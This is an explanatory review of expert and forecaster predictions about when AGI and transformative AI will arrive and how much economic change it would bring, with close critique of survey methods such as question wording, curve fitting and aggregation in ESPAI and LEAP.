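| The four Metaculus tests | Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | Median 2031 |
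| AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander | June 2026 | 50% by 2034 |
| LEAP's definition, and most panelists agree | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 40% by 2050 |
| AGI | Hassabis | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| **Beyond most definitions of AGI** | | | |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Superhuman AI | Sentinel | November 2026 | About 2028 |
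| Superintelligence | Christiano | November 2026 | About 33% within a year |

### Why are the dates so far apart?

The dates differ partly because the forecasts define their milestones differently. An automated AI researcher, for instance, could exist years before AGI as LEAP defines it. The forecasts also assume different conditions. Lifland and colleagues exclude a deliberate slowdown and Christiano assumes the current pace continues, while LEAP's panelists had to allow for regulation, war and anything else that might cause delay.

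But differences in definition can't explain the largest gap. TED-AI would have to be more capable than LEAP's AGI, yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP also requires the system to be on sale, affordable and widely recognised as AGI, but those requirements seem unlikely to add more than a few years if AI could already do all white-collar work.

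Evidence from inside the companies matters more. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The faster trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. LEAP's panelists answered six months before METR published this evidence. A new survey wave would probably give earlier dates, but this evidence alone seems unlikely to move a median from 2050 to 2028.

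Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic removed the most important data from the public report, saying the data could help competitors. METR's access depends on Anthropic's cooperation. A cautious forecaster could reasonably change their forecast less than Lifland did, especially since METR's range starts at a speed-up of only 1.3.

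Forecasts of early dates are probably less independent than they look, because people who think superintelligence is close are more likely to make a career of forecasting it. Mother Jones calls the AI safety community a small world, and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. When several members of this community change their dates in the same week after reading the same report, their changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. But the AI Futures Project moved its dates later in early 2026, when progress was slower than its forecasters expected, so they don't treat all news as a sign that AI is close.

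Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for company leaders' early dates than it might seem. Executives benefit when investors believe powerful AI is near, but the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants companies to pause, gives earlier dates than Hassabis, and Christiano wants a pause too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also finds that company leaders' forecasts over the previous 18 months were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters expected much slower progress than occurred. Commercial interest more obviously affected what Anthropic let METR publish.

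Most of the remaining disagreement is probably about what happens once AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect little delay between SAR and AI that can do every office job. LEAP's panelists leave two decades between day-long software tasks and AGI, which is hard to reconcile with that view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a related disagreement. Some people give late dates because they expect slower progress on benchmarks, while others expect fast progress on benchmarks but think it is weak evidence of progress on real work. Better benchmark scores would change the first group's minds much more than the second's.

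Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in their own forecast. Progress might stall for lack of computing power, and then 2034 could be too early, or it might speed up so much that even forecasts for 2028 would be too late.

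## How large a change do experts expect AI to bring?

A few surveys have asked how much AI would change life, rather than when AGI will arrive, and their results are hard to reconcile. In spring 2026, the experts on the LEAP panel gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. In another survey, which ended in February 2026, economists expected the American economy to grow only 3.5% a year by mid-century even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030.

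### Half of all paid work

The first of these surveys dates from 2018. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. A collection of narrow systems could meet this definition, which is close to the jobs condition in Karnofsky's longer one.

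They approached random attendees at three AI conferences that summer, and 164 people completed the survey. The researchers asked when AI could do a given share of the tasks that people do for pay, at least as well as a typical person, and avoided the terms "transformative AI" and "AGI". Some questions were about what all AI systems could do collectively, which the researchers treated as narrow AI, and others were about a single, broadly capable system. The table converts the median answers into years.

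| What AI could do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems | 2023 | 2028 | 2046 |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 2033 | 2050 | 2078 |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 2048 | 2068 | 2118 |

The typical respondent thought that narrow systems could do half of all paid tasks by 2028, more than 20 years before a single system could do 90% of them. By this survey's definition, AI could therefore become transformative long before AGI. Respondents thought a single system would take about seven years longer than a collection of narrow systems to reach 90% of tasks, but no longer to reach 99%. This may be because a collection of systems that could do nearly everything would be almost as hard to build as one general system.

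Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't ask when one system could do half of all tasks, because they couldn't imagine a broadly capable system with such large gaps in its abilities, though today's language models arguably fit that description.

The dates are estimates of when automation would be feasible, which is a weak guide to when society would change. Respondents thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018, but nothing like an industrial revolution had begun. Respondents at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two mainstream conferences.

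### The Technological Richter Scale

A more direct approach is to ask how AI will compare with earlier technologies. The forecaster Nate Silver devised the Technological Richter Scale for this purpose in his book *On the Edge*. Mowshowitz explains in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* that the scale is logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes. Each step up therefore multiplies a technology's impact. Credit cards are at Level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10 (the epoch).

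In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists where AI would be on this scale in 2040. The table shows their average probabilities, with the last row calculated from the others.

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 10, like the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Level 9, like agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 8, like electricity | 35% | 34% |
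| Level 7 or below | 30% | 34.5% |

The experts gave a combined 35% chance to Levels 9 and 10, which are the closest match to Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI" because agriculture is one of its two benchmarks. They gave another 35% to a change like electricity, which is what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mean by the term. Members of the public expected a smaller change.

The survey suggests that some panelists think AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI. The panel's average forecast for Level 9 or 10 is 35%, while its median AGI forecasts from the same survey wave imply a chance of a little over 20% that most of the panel will agree by 2040 that AGI exists. If AI had to be AGI to matter as much as agriculture, and the panel recognised AGI promptly, the first figure could not be higher than the second. The comparison is rough, because AGI could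 exist for some time before most of the panel agreed that it did, and because a few very confident people can raise an average more than a median.

LEAP had asked the same question in summer 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Among them, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If each level means ten times the impact of the one below, the expected impact rose by about 60% for experts and 150% for superforecasters in nine months. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

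Individual opinions were more stable than this suggests. Of those who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

### What economists expect

The Richter scale measures impressions of importance, so nobody will be able to check forecasts on it precisely in 2040. Karger and colleagues instead asked for forecasts of official US statistics. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicted that their study would provide the best available estimates for some time.

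The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent eight hours on it on average, so their answers probably reflect more thought than most survey answers do. But only about 3% of invited experts completed it, and only two of the economists came from a group of especially well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results.

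Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- *Slow*: AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- *Moderate*: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drive a taxi anywhere a person can.
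- *Rapid*: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days and outperform every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. The rapid scenario would therefore satisfy most definitions of AGI, and it also includes capable robots. But the scenarios cover only what AI *could* do, and the instructions included a reminder that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use.

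On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, about the same as the economists' 61%.

This table shows the economists' median forecasts. The last column is their forecast when they weren't told to assume any scenario.

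| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity, 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Share of work hours that use generative AI, 2050 | 25% | 45% | 62% | 40% |

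The groups differed more about the long run, especially in the rapid scenario. In the next table, growth is the annual average for 2045–49. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Forecasts for around 2050 | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| GDP growth, rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
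| Growth in total factor productivity, overall | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Growth in total factor productivity, rapid | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labour force participation, rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Growth of 3.5% would be a good result for a rich country, though still below the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. By 2050, the American economy would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast, which is roughly how much it has grown since 2016. No group's median was close to the 30% growth that some economists call explosive.

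The expected change in employment is larger. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55.0% in 2050. The annual rate has not been below 60% since the 1960s. Some of the fall would happen anyway as the population ages, so Karger and colleagues isolated AI's effect by comparing this forecast with the one for the slow scenario (59.2%). The gap of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million adults, is 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. Unemployment hardly rises in the economists' forecasts because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. AI experts expected higher unemployment, reaching 8% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

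In the rapid scenario, economists also expected the richest 10% of households to own 80% of American wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023. The share was last that high in 1939.

The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. For 2045–49 in the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80% range for economic growth ran from 1% to 7% a year, and the AI experts' ran from 2.3% to 9.3%. For labor force participation in 2050, the economists' range was 45.5% to 61%. At the lower end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

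### Why would such capable AI add so little growth?

In their written explanations, the economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. Karger and colleagues report that some economists also expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy. Others pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and several doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

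An ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change could all offset AI's benefits. A few economists thought rapid AI progress might itself reduce GDP by putting people out of work or causing unrest.

Respondents with the highest growth forecasts emphasised scientific breakthroughs, which they thought would outweigh all of this. Some also questioned whether American GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a different world.

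Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, because the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029 and the rapid scenario only has to come true by the end of 2030. It is a much weaker reason to expect little extra growth in the late 2040s, because employers would by then have had at least 15 years to adopt AI and robots that were as cheap and reliable as the people they could replace.

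The forecasts for jobs also seem hard to reconcile with the scenario. Economists expected white-collar work to stay at about 20% of the labour force through 2050, even though in the scenario AI surpasses every paralegal and clerical worker 20 years earlier. AI experts expected the share to fall only to 18%, and superforecasters to 16%. A 25% gain in output is small by the standards of growth models. In the simplest model of tasks and bottlenecks, automating a fifth of all work would produce that gain even under the least favourable assumption about substitution, provided displaced workers find other jobs.

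In a model by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, AI's effect on economic growth depends heavily on adoption. In the extreme case, AI actually does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Anthropic sells AI, but the contrast with the economists' forecasts doesn't depend on the exact figure. AI that employers use for half of cognitive work could have a far larger effect than more capable AI that they mostly leave unused.

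The economists probably didn't expect a one-off boom from automation between 2030 and 2044, though the survey didn't ask about growth in those years and so could have missed one. In the rapid scenario, they expected the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050, after inflation, compared with $93,000 overall. A boom might have raised the median household's income very little, especially as they expected labour's share of output to fall to 45%, but their explanations are mostly about delay.

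Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question. Respondents who departed from the scenarios as written tended to assume slower progress in robotics, so some were forecasting the effects of less capable AI than the rapid scenario specifies. If AI did become as capable as that scenario specifies, growth of 3.5% looks too low, unless laws, public resistance or shortages kept much of the AI out of use for decades.

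### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Karger and colleagues argue that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how capable it will become. They pooled the economists' forecasts and divided the variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, into two parts. If *p* is the probability of the rapid scenario and *d* is the difference between average growth in that scenario and in the other two, then

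total variance = average variance within scenarios + p(1 − p)d²

Uncertainty and disagreement about which AI scenario will happen account for only 5% of the total variance in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030. Nearly all of this 5% is each economist's own uncertainty, although a summary of the study quoted by Marginal Revolution attributes it to disagreement about AI's capabilities. Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen accounts for just 0.3% of the variance, while disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16%. Almost all the rest is individual uncertainty about growth within a scenario.

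The scenarios account for a small share of the variance partly because the growth forecasts are modest. With *p* at 14% and *d* at about one percentage point, p(1 − p)d² is about 0.12, out of a total variance of 2.2. If economists had expected 15% growth in the rapid scenario, with the same spread of opinion within each scenario, this term would have made up about 90% of the total. So the result shows that these economists think AI's capabilities matter little for growth, but not whether they are right, which is the point in dispute.

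Two people who chose the same scenario could have imagined AI with quite different abilities, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

This study's results are also in tension with LEAP's Richter scale results. LEAP's experts gave a 35% chance of a change at least as large as agriculture by 2040. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, the typical economist saw only a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7% a year by the late 2040s. Economists are a minority of LEAP's experts, which could explain part of the gap. AI might also change war, politics or family life enormously without raising GDP much. The growth forecasts are still the better evidence about the economy, because "as important as agriculture" is more open to interpretation than a percentage.

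### What do AI researchers expect after HLMI?

AI researchers have answered a different question, about what would happen once machines reached human level. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents to suppose that HLMI would exist at some point, and then asked how soon afterwards AI might greatly surpass every human in most professions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has two similar questions, each with just under 300 answers. The table gives the median probabilities.

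| What would follow HLMI | Year of survey | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 2012–13 | 10% | 75% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 2023 | 10% | 60% |
| Technology improves dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast | 2023 | 20% | 80% |

Few respondents expected an abrupt jump to superintelligence, but most thought it likely within a generation. The first two rows aren't strictly comparable. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only had to match a typical human in most professions, so it was further from superintelligence than the HLMI in the 2023 survey. Under the 2023 question, AI also counted as "vastly better" if it was only vastly cheaper, which is a lower standard than the usual definition of superintelligence.

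Müller and Bostrom also found that answers to the 30-year question varied between groups, with a median of 90% among people who had attended AGI conferences and 50% among the most cited AI researchers.

Many researchers surveyed in 2023 seem to think that human-level AI could greatly accelerate technology without superintelligence. Respondents thought a tenfold acceleration of technology was more likely than vastly better AI, both within two years of HLMI and within 30. If they had thought that only superintelligence could speed up technology that much, they should have rated the acceleration no more likely than superintelligence. Different people answered the two questions, but the survey assigned the questions at random, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in opinion.

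They were less sure about the usual explanation for such an acceleration. A third group of 299 researchers read a short version of the intelligence-explosion argument, in which AI does nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Grace and colleagues report that the median was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Of these medians, only the chance of vastly better AI within 30 years changed between 2016 and 2023, rising from 50% to 60%.

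Researchers also saw a considerable chance of extreme outcomes for humanity. Respondents in 2023 gave, on average, a 23% chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and a 9% chance that it would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey gave 24% and 18%.

The economists expected much less acceleration. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was that total factor productivity, the usual measure of technological progress, would be growing 2.5% a year by 2050. A tenfold acceleration from the current rate would mean growth of about 10% a year. Two things may explain part of the gap: the rapid scenario falls a little short of HLMI, which covers *every* task, and new technology can take a long time to affect productivity. Still, the two professions seem to disagree about what human-level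 AI would do. Both have limited expertise on this question, since AI researchers know little about how firms adopt technology and economists have mostly studied technologies that couldn't do research.

AI research could also accelerate for some time before the rest of the economy benefits much, if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Field and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2025 whether developers would release systems capable of advanced AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such systems for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. Some thought that a release would help competitors, or that scarce computing power would be worth more in the company's own research. Others doubted that companies could afford to hold back products while they needed revenue and new investment.

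## How far do the dates depend on the question and on who answers?

AI researchers' answers to a single survey, the 2023 round of ESPAI, can yield a 50% date of 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116. The date depends on whether the question is about tasks or occupations, whether respondents give years or probabilities, and how analysts combine the answers. It also depends on who responds, but the measured differences between groups are much smaller.

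### Tasks or occupations?

The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, should be able to do the surgeon's job.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, and they mention three possibilities:

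- Respondents may think tasks and occupations are less closely connected than the definitions imply.
- Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Only the FAOL question came after a series of questions about particular occupations.

The instruction about disruption can't explain much. Among respondents who supplied probabilities, the average chance of HLMI within ten years was 18.3%, and the average chance of FAOL was 6.0%. Suppose the two groups differed only because those who answered about FAOL allowed for wars and other disasters that would stop research. They would then have to expect such a disaster within ten years with a probability of

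1 − 6.0/18.3 = 67%

Hardly anyone is that pessimistic. The same calculation for 20 years, with averages of 34.7% and 12.3%, gives 65%. The risk of a disaster should grow over time, so respondents probably didn't have disruption in mind.

The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for it too. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Someone who has just predicted that AI won't be able to replace physicists until 2120 can't consistently give an earlier date for *all* occupations. Respondents who got the HLMI question weren't first asked to think about the occupations that are hardest to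 automate.

Other answers in the survey fit this explanation. The combined 50% dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the date for HLMI, by which time machines should already be able to do everything in both jobs. The date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics also comes after HLMI, and that question was about a task rather than an occupation, so the word "occupation" can't be the whole explanation. Researchers seem to give later dates when they have a specific, difficult piece of work in mind than when they think about "every task" in the abstract.

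This is still a guess, because nobody has tested it directly. The survey team could test it by asking some respondents, just before the HLMI question, to name the hardest task they can think of and estimate when AI will be able to do it. If these respondents gave HLMI dates several decades later than the others did, the order of the questions would explain most of the gap. If their dates were about the same, respondents probably do think an occupation involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for the results.

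Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly. They asked researchers how long each had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If each area continues at the same pace, the median one will reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But reaching human level in the median area is a much easier milestone than AI doing everything, so this estimate only weakly supports the earlier date.

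Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The survey team has sometimes done the same. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives a headline date for HLMI and says it "biasedly" leaves out the answers about FAOL.

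### Years or probabilities?

ESPAI asks half of its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. In 2023, this choice alone doubled the estimated time until a 50% chance of HLMI, from 17 years (2040) among respondents who gave years to 34 years (2057) among those who gave probabilities.

The effect is visible before any statistical processing. The table shows the median answers that Adamczewski reports, with the range of the middle 70% in brackets.

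| What respondents had to supply | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2–20) | 40 (10–100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7–50) | 70 (20–200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15–100) | 100 (35–500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0–50%) | 0% (0–10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4–75%) | 2% (0–30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% (10–95%) | 10% (0–60%) |

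When respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, their median answers were five years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. When they were asked how probable HLMI was within a given number of years, the median answers reached 10% at ten years and 50% at 40 years. For FAOL, the table allows a comparison only at 10%, which was reached at 40 or 50 years depending on the question, a proportionally smaller difference.

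The same thing happened with individual occupations. Among people who gave probabilities, the median respondent put the chance that AI would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043 at 50%. Among those who gave years, about 85% of the answers were earlier than 2043.

One possible reason is that the years in the question influence the answers. A researcher who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" might take them as a hint about the reasonable range and spread the probabilities across it. A researcher who has to supply a year gets no such hint and might choose a small round number. The survey team could test this by offering some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead, which should lead to earlier dates if the hint matters.

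ESPAI's published date of 2047 combines both halves of the sample and therefore falls between 2040 and 2057. The split has been the same in each round, so it can't explain why the dates have moved over time. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts for HLMI was fewer years away than the combined forecast had been in 2022. Comparisons with other surveys are less safe, because asking only for years might produce a date a decade or more earlier than asking only for probabilities, even if the respondents have the same opinions.

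Answers about very small probabilities can depend even more on wording. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to working with numbers. This is still a good reason not to rely heavily on the smallest probabilities in any of these surveys, though nobody has found an effect this large for dates.

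### How do thousands of answers become one curve?

ESPAI's published curve is an average of the gamma distributions that Grace and colleagues fitted to each respondent's three points. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of the points but usually not all three.

The fitting procedure chooses the curve with the smallest total squared error,

Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

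where pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave and qᵢ is the curve's probability at the same point. This treats a mistake near certainty as no worse than one in the middle. One respondent thought an event had a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The squared error is about 0.01, the same as for turning 50% into 60%. But the odds went from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, which is a completely different opinion.

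Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. He proposes replacing the squared error with the log loss,

−Σ[pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

which heavily penalises false certainty. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change makes much difference to the combined forecast, because most of the original fits were good enough. The gamma distribution is therefore a real flaw in the method, but not an important one for the headline dates.

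How analysts combine the individual curves matters much more. They can't simply average the years, because some people answer "never", which Grace and colleagues record as 100 million years. The average answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" per 100 respondents would be enough to produce this figure.

Averaging the probabilities for each year avoids the problem, but it hardly distinguishes between someone who thinks an event is unlikely and someone who thinks it is nearly impossible. An alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, or 1/99, and a probability of 10% means odds of 1/9. To combine them:

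1. Multiply the odds, which gives 1/891.
2. Take the square root, which gives about 1/30.
3. Convert this back into a probability, which gives 3.2%.

| Two forecasts | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the second row, one forecaster is ten times more doubtful than in the first. The ordinary average barely changes, while the geometric mean falls by more than two-thirds. This sensitivity is an advantage if the forecaster has good reasons for the doubt, and a disadvantage if the forecaster is just overconfident.

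The geometric mean doesn't work for ESPAI's data, because a single answer of zero probability makes the result zero. An analyst could first replace extreme answers with milder ones, but the result would then depend on how much milder they were. Adamczewski found that the ordinary average behaves roughly like a geometric mean in which every probability below 10% is raised to 10% and every one above 90% is lowered to 90%. He considers that an extreme correction, especially since the survey asked half of the respondents for their 10% and 90% dates.

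He uses the median instead, so in any given year half of the individual curves are above the combined one and half are below. Its main advantage is convenience, because the median of the years and the median of the probabilities give the same curve. He has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the average.

The choice between the average and the median matters most when opinions are polarised. For FAOL by 2100, one large group of respondents gave a probability near zero and another gave a probability near 100%. The average falls between the two groups, where few answers lie. The median stays near the doubtful group's answers until slightly more than half of the respondents expect FAOL, and then rises quickly. The median curve therefore starts rising later than the average, then catches up.

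Adamczewski's preferred forecast uses the median and gives equal weight to the questions about HLMI and FAOL. The table compares it with the forecast from the original method. His recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, six years earlier than the published date.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
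| Both questions, combined with the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date is 26 years later than the published date for HLMI. Including the answers about FAOL would have made it much later even with the average instead of the median. The average probability by 2047 was 50% for HLMI but less than 20% for FAOL, so the average across both questions would have been less than 35%. But the 80% date is earlier than for either question alone, which can only result from using the median.

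Adamczewski argues that a single forecast would stop people from choosing whichever of the two dates suits them. He also says combining tasks and occupations would be consistent with the survey team's existing practice, since it already combines respondents who supplied years with those who supplied probabilities, even though their answers differ a lot. This is reasonable if HLMI and FAOL are the same event. But the combined date, 2073, is a compromise between two groups who gave very different answers, and it would change if the groups were weighted differently. Anyone who quotes it should probably give the separate dates as well.

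His most useful recommendation is to show how much researchers disagree. A quarter of them put the chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with a typical colleague in the field about when HLMI would arrive, 44% reported little disagreement.

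### LEAP's misreported question

The first report from LEAP shows that a forecast's meaning can also change between the questionnaire and the summary. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked LEAP's panelists what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, but FRI reported that the average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance.

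The two questions can have very different answers, as the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, demonstrates with some invented numbers. In a slightly simplified version, a panelist believes that:

- there is a 23% chance of rapid progress
- if progress is rapid, 90% of the panel will say so
- if it isn't, 20% of the panel will still say it was

The share of the panel that this person should expect to choose "rapid" is

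0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

FRI scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because the panelist considers that share by far the most likely. A panelist with the same belief could therefore answer 20%, 23% or 36%.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a panelist with the same opinion of the panel answered 23%, that would imply the panelist saw only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. The same answer from someone who trusted the panel more would imply a different probability.

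Most panelists probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly because it described the scenarios in detail, and it didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster has admitted misreading it, and others probably did too. So the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions, and we can't separate them now.

FRI corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes, because it can count those votes and score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. It said this design also reduces the influence of a stubborn forecaster who would choose "rapid" whatever happened. FRI added that the error has little effect on the report's main findings because they rest on several pieces of evidence.

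That is a good reason to include a question FRI can score, but not to leave out the simpler one. titotal suggests asking panelists directly how likely each scenario is, then asking them to predict what the panel will say. The first answer would show what they believe about AI, and the second how well they forecast. LEAP's date for AGI has a milder version of the same problem, because panelists had to estimate when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed.

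Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, separately objects that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no option to choose. Even in that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard worries that calling this much progress "slow" made the other scenarios seem more likely.

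One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the *best* match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists apparently thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. This suggests the scenario was not absurdly ambitious, but it doesn't show whether the label influenced people. To find out, FRI would have to give some panelists a different set of scenarios. The survey of economists by Karger and colleagues used very similar scenarios, so the same doubt applies to its probabilities.

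### Who answers?

About 85% of the researchers ESPAI's team contacted in 2023 didn't take part, and about 90% didn't in 2024. If their opinions about AI differ from those of the researchers who answered, the results could be wrong however carefully the team words its questions.

To check, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Some groups were clearly underrepresented:

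- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.
- Researchers from Asia were 84% as likely to respond.

Underrepresentation matters only if a group also gives different answers. Citations and time in the field had no significant effect on the date for HLMI, but respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of those who answered the question. If they had responded at the average rate, they would have made up about 46%, which would bring the combined date forward by

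0.07 × 11 ≈ 0.8 years

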